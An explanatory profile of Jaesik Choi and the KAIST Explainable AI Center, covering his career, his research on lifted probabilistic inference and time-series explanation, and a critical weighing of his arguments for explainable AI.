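# Jaesik Choi, director of the KAIST Explainable AI Center: research background and stated views

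## Who is Jaesik Choi, and how did he come to direct the center?

Jaesik Choi is a South Korean computer scientist and a professor at KAIST, a national university for science and technology. Since July 2017 he has directed the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center (XAIC), which South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT founded to study how AI systems can explain their outputs to people. He also founded and runs INEEJI, an industrial AI company, and in November 2025 he joined the government's National AI Strategy Committee.

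Choi's standing in Korean research on trustworthy AI comes largely from the center. The ministry has put 28.4 billion won into two explainable AI projects under his leadership. In its *KAIST XAI Tutorial Series* (2025), the center describes itself as the largest group of explainable AI researchers in the country. Few academic groups anywhere have had nine years of nearly unbroken state funding for this one subject.

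### Explainable AI and the black box

Most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs are right often enough. The result is usually a black box, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why. Li writes in *데이터사이언스 특강*, the outline of a course at Seoul National University, that sometimes even the designers cannot explain why a trained model came to a particular decision. A system can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that show people why an AI system gave a particular output, or how it works inside.

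A bank might decide on loans with a scorecard that gives 30 points for a steady job and subtracts 25 for a missed payment in the past year, with approval at 20 points or more. An applicant with a steady job and one missed payment gets 5 points and is refused. The sum is the reason for the refusal, so anyone who can add can check it. They can also see that without the missed payment, the applicant would have had 30 points and been approved. This scorecard is a readable model, which means its builders made it simple enough to follow from the start.

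Now suppose the bank uses a large neural network instead. The network takes in two hundred facts about the applicant and puts the risk of default at 31%, when the bank's limit is 20%. There is no short sum to read, but the bank can compute a post-hoc explanation, which is an explanation for a model that has already been trained. In a crude version, the bank replaces the missed payment with a clean record, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the network again. If the risk falls to 14%, the missed payment gets a score of 17 percentage points. Repeating this for income, debts and the rest gives the bank an input attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

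This explanation is a second calculation, and it can misdescribe the first. For example, the network might raise the risk only when a missed payment and a low income occur together. Changing either one removes all of the extra risk, so the crude method attributes the full increase to each, and the applicant doesn't learn that the combination was the problem. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the model computes. A scorecard avoids this problem, but a bank that already depends on a neural network would have to replace the network to use one.

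Financial News' *Transforming AI Training Data into Natural Language... Decoding the AI Black Box* (2025) reports that earlier explainable AI research concentrated on post-hoc explanations. In *Welcome to XAIC*, Choi sets a broader goal for his center, which is to develop techniques that produce explainable models and that, combined with good explanation methods, let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. This goal matches, almost word for word, the one that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set in 2016 for its own explainable AI program. David Gunning, who ran that program, later wrote an article with Choi.

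The loan example also resembles the center's own work. In December 2019, KEB Hana Bank began funding a 79-million-won project to show how a model predicts which companies will fall behind on their loans.

### From Seoul to KAIST

The dates in this table come from Choi (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| August 2004 | BS in computer engineering, Seoul National University |
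| May 2012 | PhD in computer science, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign |
| May 2012 to January 2013 | Postdoctoral research associate, University of Illinois |
| January to July 2013 | Postdoctoral fellow, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| July 2013 to August 2017 | Assistant professor, UNIST |
| July 2017 to present | Director, Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center |
| September 2017 to August 2019 | Associate professor, UNIST |
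| January 2019 to present | Chief executive, INEEJI |
| September 2019 to August 2024 | Associate professor, KAIST |
| September 2024 to present | Full professor, KAIST |
| March 2025 to present | Endowed chair professor, KAIST |

Choi wrote his doctoral thesis at Illinois under Eyal Amir. *Lifted Inference for Relational Hybrid Models* dealt with ways to compute probabilities for a whole group of interchangeable objects at once. He then spent half a year at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, working on machine learning with large datasets. He kept an affiliation there after he left, until October 2018 according to his CV or August 2019 according to the biography on his own laboratory's website.

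In July 2013 he joined the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), where he named his new group the Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Lab, after the work he was doing. No paper, grant or invited talk on his CV from before July 2017 has the word "explainable" in its title. The closest is a 2016 system that writes human-readable reports about time series, which are measurements taken over time, such as daily prices.

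The ministry gave the center to Choi when he was an assistant professor with a record in statistical machine learning and its industrial uses, so the center did not grow out of an established program in explainable AI. He became an associate professor two months later. His biggest earlier grant was a 600-million-won share of a project on digital companions that had begun that April. The center's grant was about twenty-five times as big, although it had to support several institutions.

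KAIST hired Choi in September 2019 and gave him tenure two years later. His main office is in Seongnam, just south of Seoul, where he has also directed a research center of KAIST's AI graduate school since January 2020. His honors include associate membership in the National Academy of Engineering of Korea, awarded in January 2025. He also wrote "XAI—Explainable artificial intelligence" with Gunning, the man behind the American program, and four other researchers. The article appeared in *Science Robotics* in December 2019, barely two years after Choi's own center opened, and won a Frontiers of Science Award from the International Congress of Basic Science in 2025. The government had also begun to ask for his advice by the end of 2019. Choi (2020) lists a finance ministry committee from January 2019 and, soon after, two bodies that answered to the president.

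### The center's founding, move and funding

The center began as part of a much larger government plan. At a national strategy meeting on science and technology in 2016, the government picked nine fields for large research projects, including self-driving cars, precision medicine and AI. The AI project had a total budget of 170 billion won and was to run until 2023. In the summer of 2017, the ministry chose UNIST to lead the part on "next-generation" learning and reasoning, with Choi in charge. His partners were KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University's Severance Hospital and the company AItrics.

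R&D World's *UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which UNIST itself wrote, described what the money was for. Choi said in it that the main goal was to develop AI systems that explain how they reach decisions from real-world data, and that the center would investigate "models, algorithms and systems" for that purpose. UNIST argued that existing systems could not explain themselves, and that this had held AI back in medicine, finance and military operations, where reliability matters most.

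The university promised much more. It said doctors would "soon" be able to diagnose many diseases from patients' records and brain images, and to catch pancreatic cancer and Alzheimer's disease early. Traders would predict share prices, and Ulsan firms such as Hyundai Heavy Industries and SK Energy would buy raw materials more cheaply by using AI to forecast prices. Most of this has little to do with explanation. Detecting a pancreatic tumor early depends on the system's accuracy, though an explanation may help a doctor decide whether to believe the result. The university promoted explainable AI partly on the general promise of AI, which is common in university announcements. The launch text is a poor standard for judging the center's later work, and it is fairer to hold Choi to his own narrower statement.

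The center formally opened on September 25, 2017, with a signboard ceremony in a UNIST engineering building, attended by about thirty guests, including officials from the ministry and the city. UNIST's *The Signboard Hanging Ceremony of Explainable AI Research Center* gives the research funding as 1.5 billion won. This is almost certainly a slip for 15 billion, since the launch text gives 15 billion for up to five years and the CV gives 15.4 billion (roughly 14 million US dollars at the exchange rate of the time) for July 2017 to December 2021. The ceremony notice also lists four partner universities, while the launch text names three, so the notice seems to have been written less carefully.

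Ulsan added 400 million won over four years and had worked with UNIST on the project since the planning stage. UNIST's president said at the opening that the city would become a core industrial base of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Choi left for KAIST two years later.

The center moved with him, though no public account of the transfer has come to light. His CV lists a single, continuous directorship at "KAIST/UNIST" from July 2017, while a speaker biography from the KAIST XAI Center dates his directorship at KAIST from 2019. The first grant still had more than two years to run at that point, and he remained its principal investigator, the researcher who answers to the funder for the project. KAIST had also been a partner since the launch. The center probably consisted, in practice, of Choi and his grant, and so moved when he did. It belonged to KAIST by the spring of 2022, when the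 ministry awarded it the next project as a KAIST institution.

That second project has 13 billion won in funding, about 10.5 million dollars at the time, for the 57 months from April 2022 to December 2026. Its monthly funding is about a fifth lower than that of the first project, which ran for 54 months. The aim also became more specific. The first grant had a broad title, "A Machine Learning and Statistical Inference Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence". The second is for "plug-and-play" explainable AI, meaning explanation software that people can attach to a model they already have. *PnPXAI* (2025) presents such a tool, which detects the type of network, recommends explanation methods that will work on it, and tunes their settings. In the loan example, the bank would keep its neural network and add the explanations afterwards. The center's stated goal still includes explainable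 models, but its largest current project is on post-hoc explanation.

The grant runs out at the end of this month, and no announcement of a successor grant had been found by early December 2026. This need not mean that the center will close, since Choi remained director through a three-month gap between the first grant and the second. But company grants could hardly keep the center at its present scale through a longer gap. The five on his CV that began in 2023, from Kakao Bank, Hyundai Motors, Samsung Electronics and (twice) the internet company NAVER, total 515 million won, while the ministry's project brings in an average of 2.7 billion won a year.

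## What did he work on before explainable AI?

From about 2010 until the center opened, Choi worked mainly on how to compute probabilities for systems with thousands or millions of related quantities, such as a country's house prices or a river basin's water levels, without the computation growing too large for any computer. His CV also lists papers on robot navigation and two patents on blocking spam. He turned to explanation late in this period, with a system that describes time series in English.

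### From graphical models to lifted inference

Suppose an analyst wants to describe whether the mortgage rate rises this year and whether each of 19 houses loses value. A full table of probabilities for these 20 yes-or-no quantities needs just over a million entries, one for every combination. A probabilistic graphical model represents the quantities as a graph, with links between those that depend directly on each other. If the houses have nothing in common except the mortgage rate, the graph has 19 links and needs only 39 numbers, one for the chance that the rate rises and two for each house's chance of losing value, with and without a rise.

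Inference means computing the probability of something unknown from what the analyst has observed. One standard method removes the other quantities from the model one at a time by summing over their possible values. The order matters a lot. Removing the mortgage rate first links every house to every other house, because a fall in one price is now a clue about all the rest.

A relational model applies one rule to a whole class of objects. In *Statistical inference with graphical models*, a set of lecture slides from January 2014, Choi uses the rule that a one-point rise in the mortgage rate lowers the price of any home in a town by 3%, give or take random noise. Ordinary inference, however, makes a separate copy of the rule for each house. Choi puts the US housing market at 75.56 million units. If the work grows with the cube of that number, as it does for some common methods, inference takes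 about 4 × 10²³ steps.

Lifted inference avoids these copies by working on the whole group of interchangeable houses at once. David Poole, who later sat on Choi's thesis committee, published an early version in 2003. The exact methods that followed worked for quantities with a limited set of possible values, such as yes or no. Prices and water levels are continuous, and dividing them into bands loses accuracy quickly as the number of quantities grows.

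The following example does not come from Choi's papers. A market index M has mean 0 and variance 1, and the returns of 100 shares each equal M plus independent noise of variance 4. When M is removed from the model, all 100 returns depend on one another. Their covariance matrix, the table of how each pair varies together, has 10,000 entries but only two distinct values. The diagonal entries are 5, the variance of M plus that of the noise, and the rest are 1, because any two shares have only M in common.

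The returns then arrive, averaging 0.5. Each return has a weight of 1/4 as evidence about M, the inverse of its noise variance, so together they have a weight of 25. The starting belief that M is 0 has a weight of 1. The new estimate of M is therefore 25 × 0.5 / 26, or about 0.48. The analyst needs only the number of returns and their sum, not which shares went up. With a million shares, there would be more returns to add up, but the formula would be the same length.

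### Exact lifting for continuous quantities

In *Lifted Inference for Relational Continuous Models* (2010), Choi, Amir and Hill turned this kind of shortcut into a general algorithm, which they describe as the first exact lifted method for continuous quantities. Their example is a model of a recession that affects a set of markets. Each bank makes a gain or loss in each market, and these gains and losses are related to the bank's revenue.

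The gains are easy to remove because there is one for each pair of a market and a bank, and it depends directly only on that pair. The same integral removes every gain, so the algorithm computes it once. This step adapts an idea of Poole's to continuous quantities.

The revenues are harder, because each bank's revenue then depends on every market. Removing a single revenue ties all the markets to one another, which is where ordinary inference gets slow. Choi and his coauthors showed that the ties stay simple if the relationships are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve. Their model relates a market m to a revenue r through the term exp(−(m − r)²/2σ²), which is largest when the two are equal. With S markets in the model, removing one revenue leaves this term for each pair of markets:

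exp(−(mᵢ − mⱼ)²/2Sσ²)

It has the same form as before but is weaker. Every other bank would leave an identical term, so removing all B banks multiplies the exponent by B, which takes one step regardless of the number of banks.

In models with many interlinked groups, the algorithm has to remove quantities one at a time, but it keeps only one set of parameters for each pair of groups. For a fixed number of groups, the computation grows in proportion to the number of quantities. In ordinary inference it grows with the cube of that number, so doubling the quantities multiplies the computation by eight.

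To test this, Choi and colleagues timed three programs on the recession model. One used ordinary inference, another used only the shortcut for the gains, and the third used the full method. Each had an hour to compute the probabilities for the recession from one observed market and one observed revenue. They raised the number of banks, and separately the number of markets, from 2 to 2,048. Ordinary inference ran out of time at 512 banks and at 512 markets. Both lifted programs took almost the same time however many banks there were. Adding markets slowed them more. The program with one shortcut failed at 1,024 markets, while the full method finished 2,048 in about 151 seconds.

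These gains are large, but the test favored the algorithm. The model was artificial, its banks and markets were interchangeable by design, and only two observations broke that symmetry. The paper also acknowledges that the only relationships found to meet the algorithm's conditions were variants of the Gaussian, and that the algorithm could not mix continuous quantities with yes-or-no ones.

### House prices and water wells

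Choi next worked on Kalman filters, which track hidden quantities over time by making a prediction at each step and then correcting it with new measurements. Engineers use them in autopilots, robots and weather forecasting. In an ordinary Kalman filter, the computing time for each step grows with the cube of the number of quantities tracked. Lifting would reduce this by handling interchangeable quantities as a group, but it seems hard to apply because houses, for example, no longer seem interchangeable once they sell for different prices.

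Choi, Guzman-Rivera and Amir avoided this problem in *Lifted Relational Kalman Filtering* (2011). A sale changes both the estimate of what the house is worth and the uncertainty of that estimate, but only the estimate depends on the sale price. For example, if the variance is 4 before the sale and the noise in sale prices has a variance of 1, the variance afterwards is 4 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, whatever the house sold for. The filter can therefore store a separate estimate for each house and one shared set of variances and covariances for the group. It has to split a group only when some of its houses have more observations than others.

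In a simulated housing market with up to about 1,000 houses, the lifted filter's time per step grew linearly with the number of houses, while the ordinary filter's grew with the cube. Choi (2012) says in his thesis abstract that the method scales the exact Kalman filter from 1,000 variables to a billion. That is believable for a linear-time method, but only if the billion variables stay in a small number of groups.

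Real houses sell at irregular times, so the groups soon break up. In *Learning Relational Kalman Filtering*, Choi, Amir and colleagues (2015) dealt with this by merging quantities again after they had gone several steps without a direct observation. They proved that the difference between the variances of two such quantities shrinks exponentially, as long as other quantities in the group are still being measured. They also showed how to learn the filter's settings from data by averaging over each group.

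They tested it on groundwater records from 1,182 wells in the Republican River Basin in Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska. Some wells had measurements for only about 5% of the 850 months. On about 10,000 held-out measurements, the relational filter had an average error of 4.36, compared with 5.10 for the ordinary one. The relational filter was more accurate despite being the cruder model because a few measurements give a poor estimate of a well's behavior, and pooling them with data from similar wells improves it.

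Pooling also limited the filter's accuracy, though, as the 2014 slides show. In an earlier test on 3,078 wells, Choi reports an error of 4.17 feet for the ordinary filter and 3.60 feet for the relational one, which was also about twenty times faster. He then tried a mixture that used the ordinary filter's coefficients for how water levels change from month to month and grouped only the rest. The error fell to 0.83 feet, but each step took 11.49 seconds, almost as long as with the ordinary filter. Water levels evidently changed differently among wells in the same group, and most of the speed came from ignoring those differences.

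### Mixed quantities, and the limits of lifting

Two further papers dealt with models that are not purely Gaussian. In 2011 Choi, Rodrigo de Salvo Braz and Hung Bui studied aggregate factors, which tie one quantity to a summary of many others, such as how many people in a group attend a workshop. An exact method needs an entry for every possible count. They showed that a bell curve with linear constraints can approximate those entries.

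In *Lifted Relational Variational Inference* (2012), Choi and Amir moved on to models that mix yes-or-no and continuous quantities, such as whether people have jobs and how house prices change. They started from a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about exchangeable quantities, whose joint probability stays the same when any of them are swapped. An infinite series of exchangeable yes-or-no answers behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden rate at random and then generated each answer independently at that rate. An algorithm can therefore work with the hidden rate instead of the individual answers. For a finite group this is an approximation, and they proved bounds on its error.

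On the groundwater data, their method answered a query in 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 37.9 seconds for ordinary inference, and was slightly more accurate. They had sorted the wells into ten groups by mean and variance, which they acknowledged does not guarantee exchangeability.

All of these methods depend on symmetry, which individual observations tend to destroy. Chen, Ruozzi and Natarajan measured this effect on Choi's recession model in *Lifted Message Passing for Hybrid Probabilistic Inference* (2019), using their own sampling method. With 1% of the quantities observed, lifting cut the computing time from 531 seconds to 23. With 20% observed, it cut the time only from 382 seconds to 261. The 2011 Kalman filter avoids part of this problem, but it relies on a special property of Gaussian models to do so. Chen and colleagues also wrote that lifting for continuous quantities had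 mostly covered special classes of models, especially Gaussian ones. That is a fair description of Choi's exact results, but it overlooks his approximate method of 2012.

Choi kept working on the subject after he took over the center. KAIST notes that he contributed two chapters to *An Introduction to Lifted Probabilistic Inference*, which MIT Press published in 2021. Chen coauthored the chapter on mixed models.

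### Electricity data at Berkeley Lab

Much of Choi's work at Berkeley Lab was again about the amount of computation a method needs. In one project, he and his colleagues looked for change points in electricity markets, moments when the pattern of a series shifts. They used a Gaussian process, a model that treats a whole curve as uncertain and includes how strongly its values at any two times are correlated. The standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. On his website, Choi describes their 2013 version as a linear-time method for monitoring the market as data arrive.

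Another project, with Alex Sim of the lab and others, aimed to store less data. An early version was titled "Data Reduction Method with Locally Exchangeable Measures", so the project applied the idea of interchangeable quantities from his work on inference to storage. If two stretches of a record are statistically similar, one can replace the other. Choi gives a compression ratio of up to 100 for many real datasets. The method suits people who need a signal's general behavior more than its exact values. The work led to a conference paper in 2016 and a US patent in 2019.

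He also worked with the lab on a model of household electricity use, and the work won a best paper award at a 2015 conference. The model estimated baseline use, a point of comparison for studying the effect of electricity prices. Instead of lifting, it used gradient tree boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

### The relational Automatic Statistician

The closest link to explainable AI is a project in which Choi's students at UNIST built on work from Cambridge and MIT. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) presented an "automatic statistician", a program that searches for a good model of a dataset and writes a report with figures and text.

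The program builds its model from a few simple patterns: constant levels, straight lines, smooth curves, repeating cycles and noise. Each pattern has its own kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two times are related. The program can add or multiply kernels, or switch from one to another at a certain date. It starts with noise alone, tries every permitted extension, fits each one to the data, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats this up to a set number of times. The score is higher for a closer fit and lower for each extra parameter. Because every part of the final model has a plain meaning, the program can describe the model in sentences, for example as a steady rise plus a yearly cycle.

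Such a search can give misleading results when it uses only one series. Hwang, Tong and Choi (2015), in *The Automatic Statistician*, give the example of General Electric's share price around the attacks of September 11, 2001. From this series alone, the program modeled the sudden drop as part of a fast-moving smooth curve, which tells a reader very little. When the program instead searched for one kernel for General Electric, Exxon Mobil and Microsoft together, with a separate shift and scale for each company, it gave a window of time around the attacks its own constant component. A reader can see from this that something unusual happened to all three companies in that period.

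Using one kernel for every series is often too strict, so Hwang and colleagues also built a version that adds an individual kernel for each. Because searching for all of these at once would take far too long, they gave every series the same type of flexible kernel, which can imitate a wide range of patterns. This helps the fit, but that part of the model is much harder to put into words. In tests on US share prices, house price indexes and exchange rates, they found that their relational methods gave more accurate models.

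The paper describes the shared patterns as common "causes" of change, which goes too far. The program detects that three share prices have the same kind of break at the same time. It has no information about the attacks, so a human reader has to supply the cause. The version with one shared kernel treats the series as independent given that kernel, so it describes a common type of behavior but does not show whether one company's price affects another's.

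This is still a real form of explainability, because the sentences describe the model's own parts. This makes the model closer to the loan scorecard than to a neural network with a post-hoc explanation. Choi himself linked this work to explainable AI in October 2017, three months after he became director, in a talk titled "Exploiting Relations among Multiple Time Series Toward Explainable Artificial Intelligence". A 2018 workshop paper with Anh Tong, his first doctoral student, continued the project and had "explainable" in its title. In 2019, they presented a paper with nearly the same title, but without the word "explainable", at a major conference.

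Lifted inference has a weaker link to explainable AI. A rule about every house in a town is easy to read, and in the 2014 slides Choi presents the combination of logic and probability as a human-like way to represent knowledge. But his papers from that period justify relational models by their speed and accuracy, and none of their experiments tests whether a person can understand the result. DARPA's explainable AI program helped pay for the 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues, so others did see some connection.

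Choi's group kept publishing on Gaussian processes until 2021, but from 2020 most of its conference papers were about deep neural networks. These networks have no short list of patterns to turn into sentences, so the group needed different methods to explain them. It still aimed to produce explanations and remained interested in time series. Choi still rates the older work highly. Of the ten papers he lists as representative on his CV, three are on lifted inference, two are on patterns shared by several time series, and two present methods for explaining or correcting deep networks.

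## Why does he say AI must be explainable, and how strong are his reasons?

Choi has argued for explainable AI mostly in talks, and the public record of those talks is their slides. In *Conditions for Trustworthy AI* (2020), he concluded that explainable methods are "necessary for the coexistence of human and AI". He gave no argument on that slide, but his reasons appear in the examples before it, which include a fatal crash, a biased crime-prediction tool and image classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues. Some slides are in his own words, while others only show a chart or a case from someone else's work, which is weaker evidence of what he thinks.

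His reasons differ a lot in strength. The strongest is that a model can pass its tests by relying on a clue unrelated to the task. The weakest is probably the crash, which he brings up near the start of two talks.

### A death and a crime score

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Choi presents the case on a slide headed "Do We Understand AI Systems Enough?" and comments that people cannot see the mechanisms inside many complex AI systems. He used the case again two years later in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Connect AI and Human* (2022). He also mentions on both slides that the safety driver was watching a TV show.

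That detail matters more than Choi's heading suggests. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. The investigators were able to work out what the software had done. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its label for her kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each switch erased the record of her earlier positions, so the system couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

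Most of these were design decisions that the engineers could have read in their own code. Explainable AI might have helped with the labels, since an input attribution could show which sensor readings led the system to classify a woman with a bicycle as a car. But the vehicle should have slowed down for an object in its path whatever the label was. An explanation during the drive would not have helped, because the driver wasn't looking at the road.

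COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, is a better example. Choi's slide compares two defendants. One had previously attempted a burglary and went on to commit three drug offenses. The other had once resisted arrest without violence and committed no further offense. The pair comes from a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which reported that COMPAS gave the first man, who is white, a risk score of 3 out of 10 and the second, who is Black, a 10. Choi comments that AI algorithms are exposed to "data bias", "model bias" and "algorithmic bias".

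However, COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) matched its accuracy with a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. To understand such a tool, a court needs disclosure more than new research. ProPublica also found the racial pattern without access to the formula. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants.

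The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. A court that knew the formula would still have to decide which standard to use.

Still, a defendant cannot learn from group statistics why he got a 10. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had complained that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was secret. Choi's argument is strong for someone in Loomis's position, as long as "explainable" includes requiring the system's owner to disclose how it calculates the score.

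### Does the law require explanations?

In the 2022 talk, Choi cites a "right to explanation" of AI decisions, which he attributes to Articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. He adds that companies risk fines of up to 4% of global revenue, or 6% for high-risk AI. The 6% figure matches the draft of a separate law, the EU's AI Act. The final version caps fines for most breaches of its high-risk rules at 3%.

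Scholars had been arguing over that right since before the GDPR took effect in 2018. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out that the regulation's articles require only "meaningful information about the logic involved". They took this to mean a general account of how a system works. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information about the logic is hardly meaningful unless it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

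The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

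So Choi was right about the substance, though the court relied on Article 15, and his slide presented the question as settled when it was still in dispute. The right is also narrower than his wording implies. It covers only automated decisions with serious effects on a person, and a company can avoid it by having an employee actually make the decision.

The court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the earlier loan example, the bank could say that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment. The crude method from that example can produce such a statement in seconds, so the law creates a need for explanations but not for much of the research. The explanation must still be faithful, because it has to describe what the company "actually applied".

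Korea now has rules similar to the GDPR's. Since March 2024 its privacy law has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and since January 2026 its AI Basic Act has required explanations for "high-impact" AI as far as they are technically feasible. These laws give Korean companies a stronger reason to care about explainability than the GDPR did in 2022, but they aren't evidence that the explanations companies can produce are any good.

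### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to small movements by its questioner. Three slides in the 2020 talk show work from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Samek and colleagues, 2019), which describes the same kind of trick in image classifiers. One classifier was good at recognizing horses, but when the researchers computed its input attributions, the highest scores fell on a photographer's text tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared on many of the horse photos. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the car a horse.

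Ordinary testing would have missed this because the test photos carried the same tags as the training photos. The classifier would have scored well until somebody used it on untagged photos. The same flaw would clearly be dangerous in a classifier that relied on a hospital's mark on an X-ray. This example supports the use of explanation methods much better than the crash or COMPAS does.

A tag is easy to see, but explanation methods may miss subtler clues. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on false clues and checked whether explanation methods would expose them. The methods did poorly when the user did not already know what to look for, especially with a clue such as a slight blur in the background. Some input attributions also pointed to a false clue that the model wasn't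 using.

Lapuschkin and colleagues partly addressed this by computing attributions for a whole dataset and grouping similar ones, so that an odd strategy would show up as a separate cluster. A person still has to look at the cluster, realize what is wrong, and confirm it by changing the input, as the researchers did with the car. Explanations used this way are useful as leads for an investigation, which is a smaller role than being "necessary for coexistence".

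Choi also concluded in 2020 that some explanation methods "help to improve the performance of AI systems". The supporting slides show work by Trevor Darrell's group at Berkeley. The claim is safe because it covers only "some" methods. The horse classifier shows how an explanation could help. Developers could see the tag in the attributions, remove it from the photos and retrain the model. The new model might well do worse on the original test, where the tag was a reliable clue, and better everywhere else. Whether the explanation improved accuracy would then depend on the test used.

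### The DARPA influence and the case for readable models

The same talk contains a chart of performance against explainability, from the article that Choi wrote with Gunning, Stefik and three others. In it, they call explainability essential if users are to understand, trust and manage powerful AI applications. They suggest that accuracy and explainability may inherently conflict, because the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain. They also write that what makes an explanation good depends on who needs it and for what task.

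Gunning is the first author, and the article closely follows the thinking of his DARPA program, so treating it as Choi's own theory would be a mistake. The center's greeting is even closer to the program, repeating DARPA's 2016 goal almost word for word. Choi's version has "enable and users" instead of DARPA's "enable end users", which looks like a copying error. Choi's 2020 and 2022 talks both include a slide titled "A DARPA Perspective on AI", which describes machine learning as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

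DARPA wanted to help analysts and soldiers decide when to rely on a machine, and it assumed that the machine would often be a deep network. There is nothing improper in Choi sharing that goal, but he also adopted the assumption.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the assumption is wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she reproduces an earlier DARPA version of the chart and points out that it isn't based on real data. In her experience, readable models do about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, income and criminal record. Her example is a set of rules about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offenses, and anyone with more than three previous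 offenses. It predicts no new arrest for anyone else.

Rudin's second argument is about faithfulness. If a post-hoc explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it doesn't match, it is wrong for some people, and a person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong for them.

This is the most serious objection to the center's current work, and it is strongest for banks. A lender predicting late payments has a table of facts about each company, and Rudin expects readable models to do well on such data. The lender should at least try one before paying for a network and software to explain it. Her argument is weaker for images, speech and language. Her own group has built readable image classifiers, but nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does. For such systems, the practical choice is between an imperfect explanation and none.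 Choi's stated goal includes "explainable models", so it is compatible with Rudin's answer.

### What buyers need, and whether explanations earn trust

In the 2022 talk, Choi also argues that customers need explanations to trust AI products. He uses two diagrams to compare them with existing products, whose technology he calls "deterministic". A customer can trust an existing product on the basis of its functions, certificates, specifications and documents. An AI product is fully or partly autonomous, so the customer also needs "explanations of decisions of AI". The diagrams are his own or his company's, and he has an interest in the conclusion because he is chief executive of a firm that sells explainable AI to factories.

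"Deterministic" isn't quite the right word, since many trained networks always give the same output for the same input. The supplier can't write down in advance how the network will behave on every input. A blast furnace operator who gets an odd recommendation can't look it up in the manual, so an explanation would help.

However, buyers accept some products that nobody can fully explain. Alex John London made this point about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Similarly, a factory could ask for a long trial and a guaranteed error rate instead of explanations. That works while conditions stay the same, but the trial results may no longer apply if the raw material changes. An explanation might help the operator notice this before it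 causes losses.

The talk also promotes what Choi calls the first international standard on explainable AI, "initiated from Korea". Choi identifies it in *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as ISO/IEC TS 6254 and names Jaeho Lee as the Korean participant. The project began in November 2020, and ISO and IEC published the standard in 2025. It covers the aims and methods of explainability, which gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary, but a supplier can follow it and still provide a misleading explanation.

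Some evidence from factories supports Choi. Senoner and Feuerriegel (2023) report in *Augmented intelligence* that workers who saw explanations were less likely to override an AI system's correct advice. Senoner runs an industrial AI company, so he has the same kind of interest in the result as Choi does.

However, explanations can also lead people to trust wrong advice. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

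The model wrote those explanations to support its answer, and they weren't computed from its inner workings. A faithful input attribution might do better. But the result bears directly on Choi's early plans, since he told UNIST in August 2017 that his team would build software that imitates the way people explain things, in words or pictures. Software that is good at sounding like a person giving reasons can lead people to trust it more than they should.

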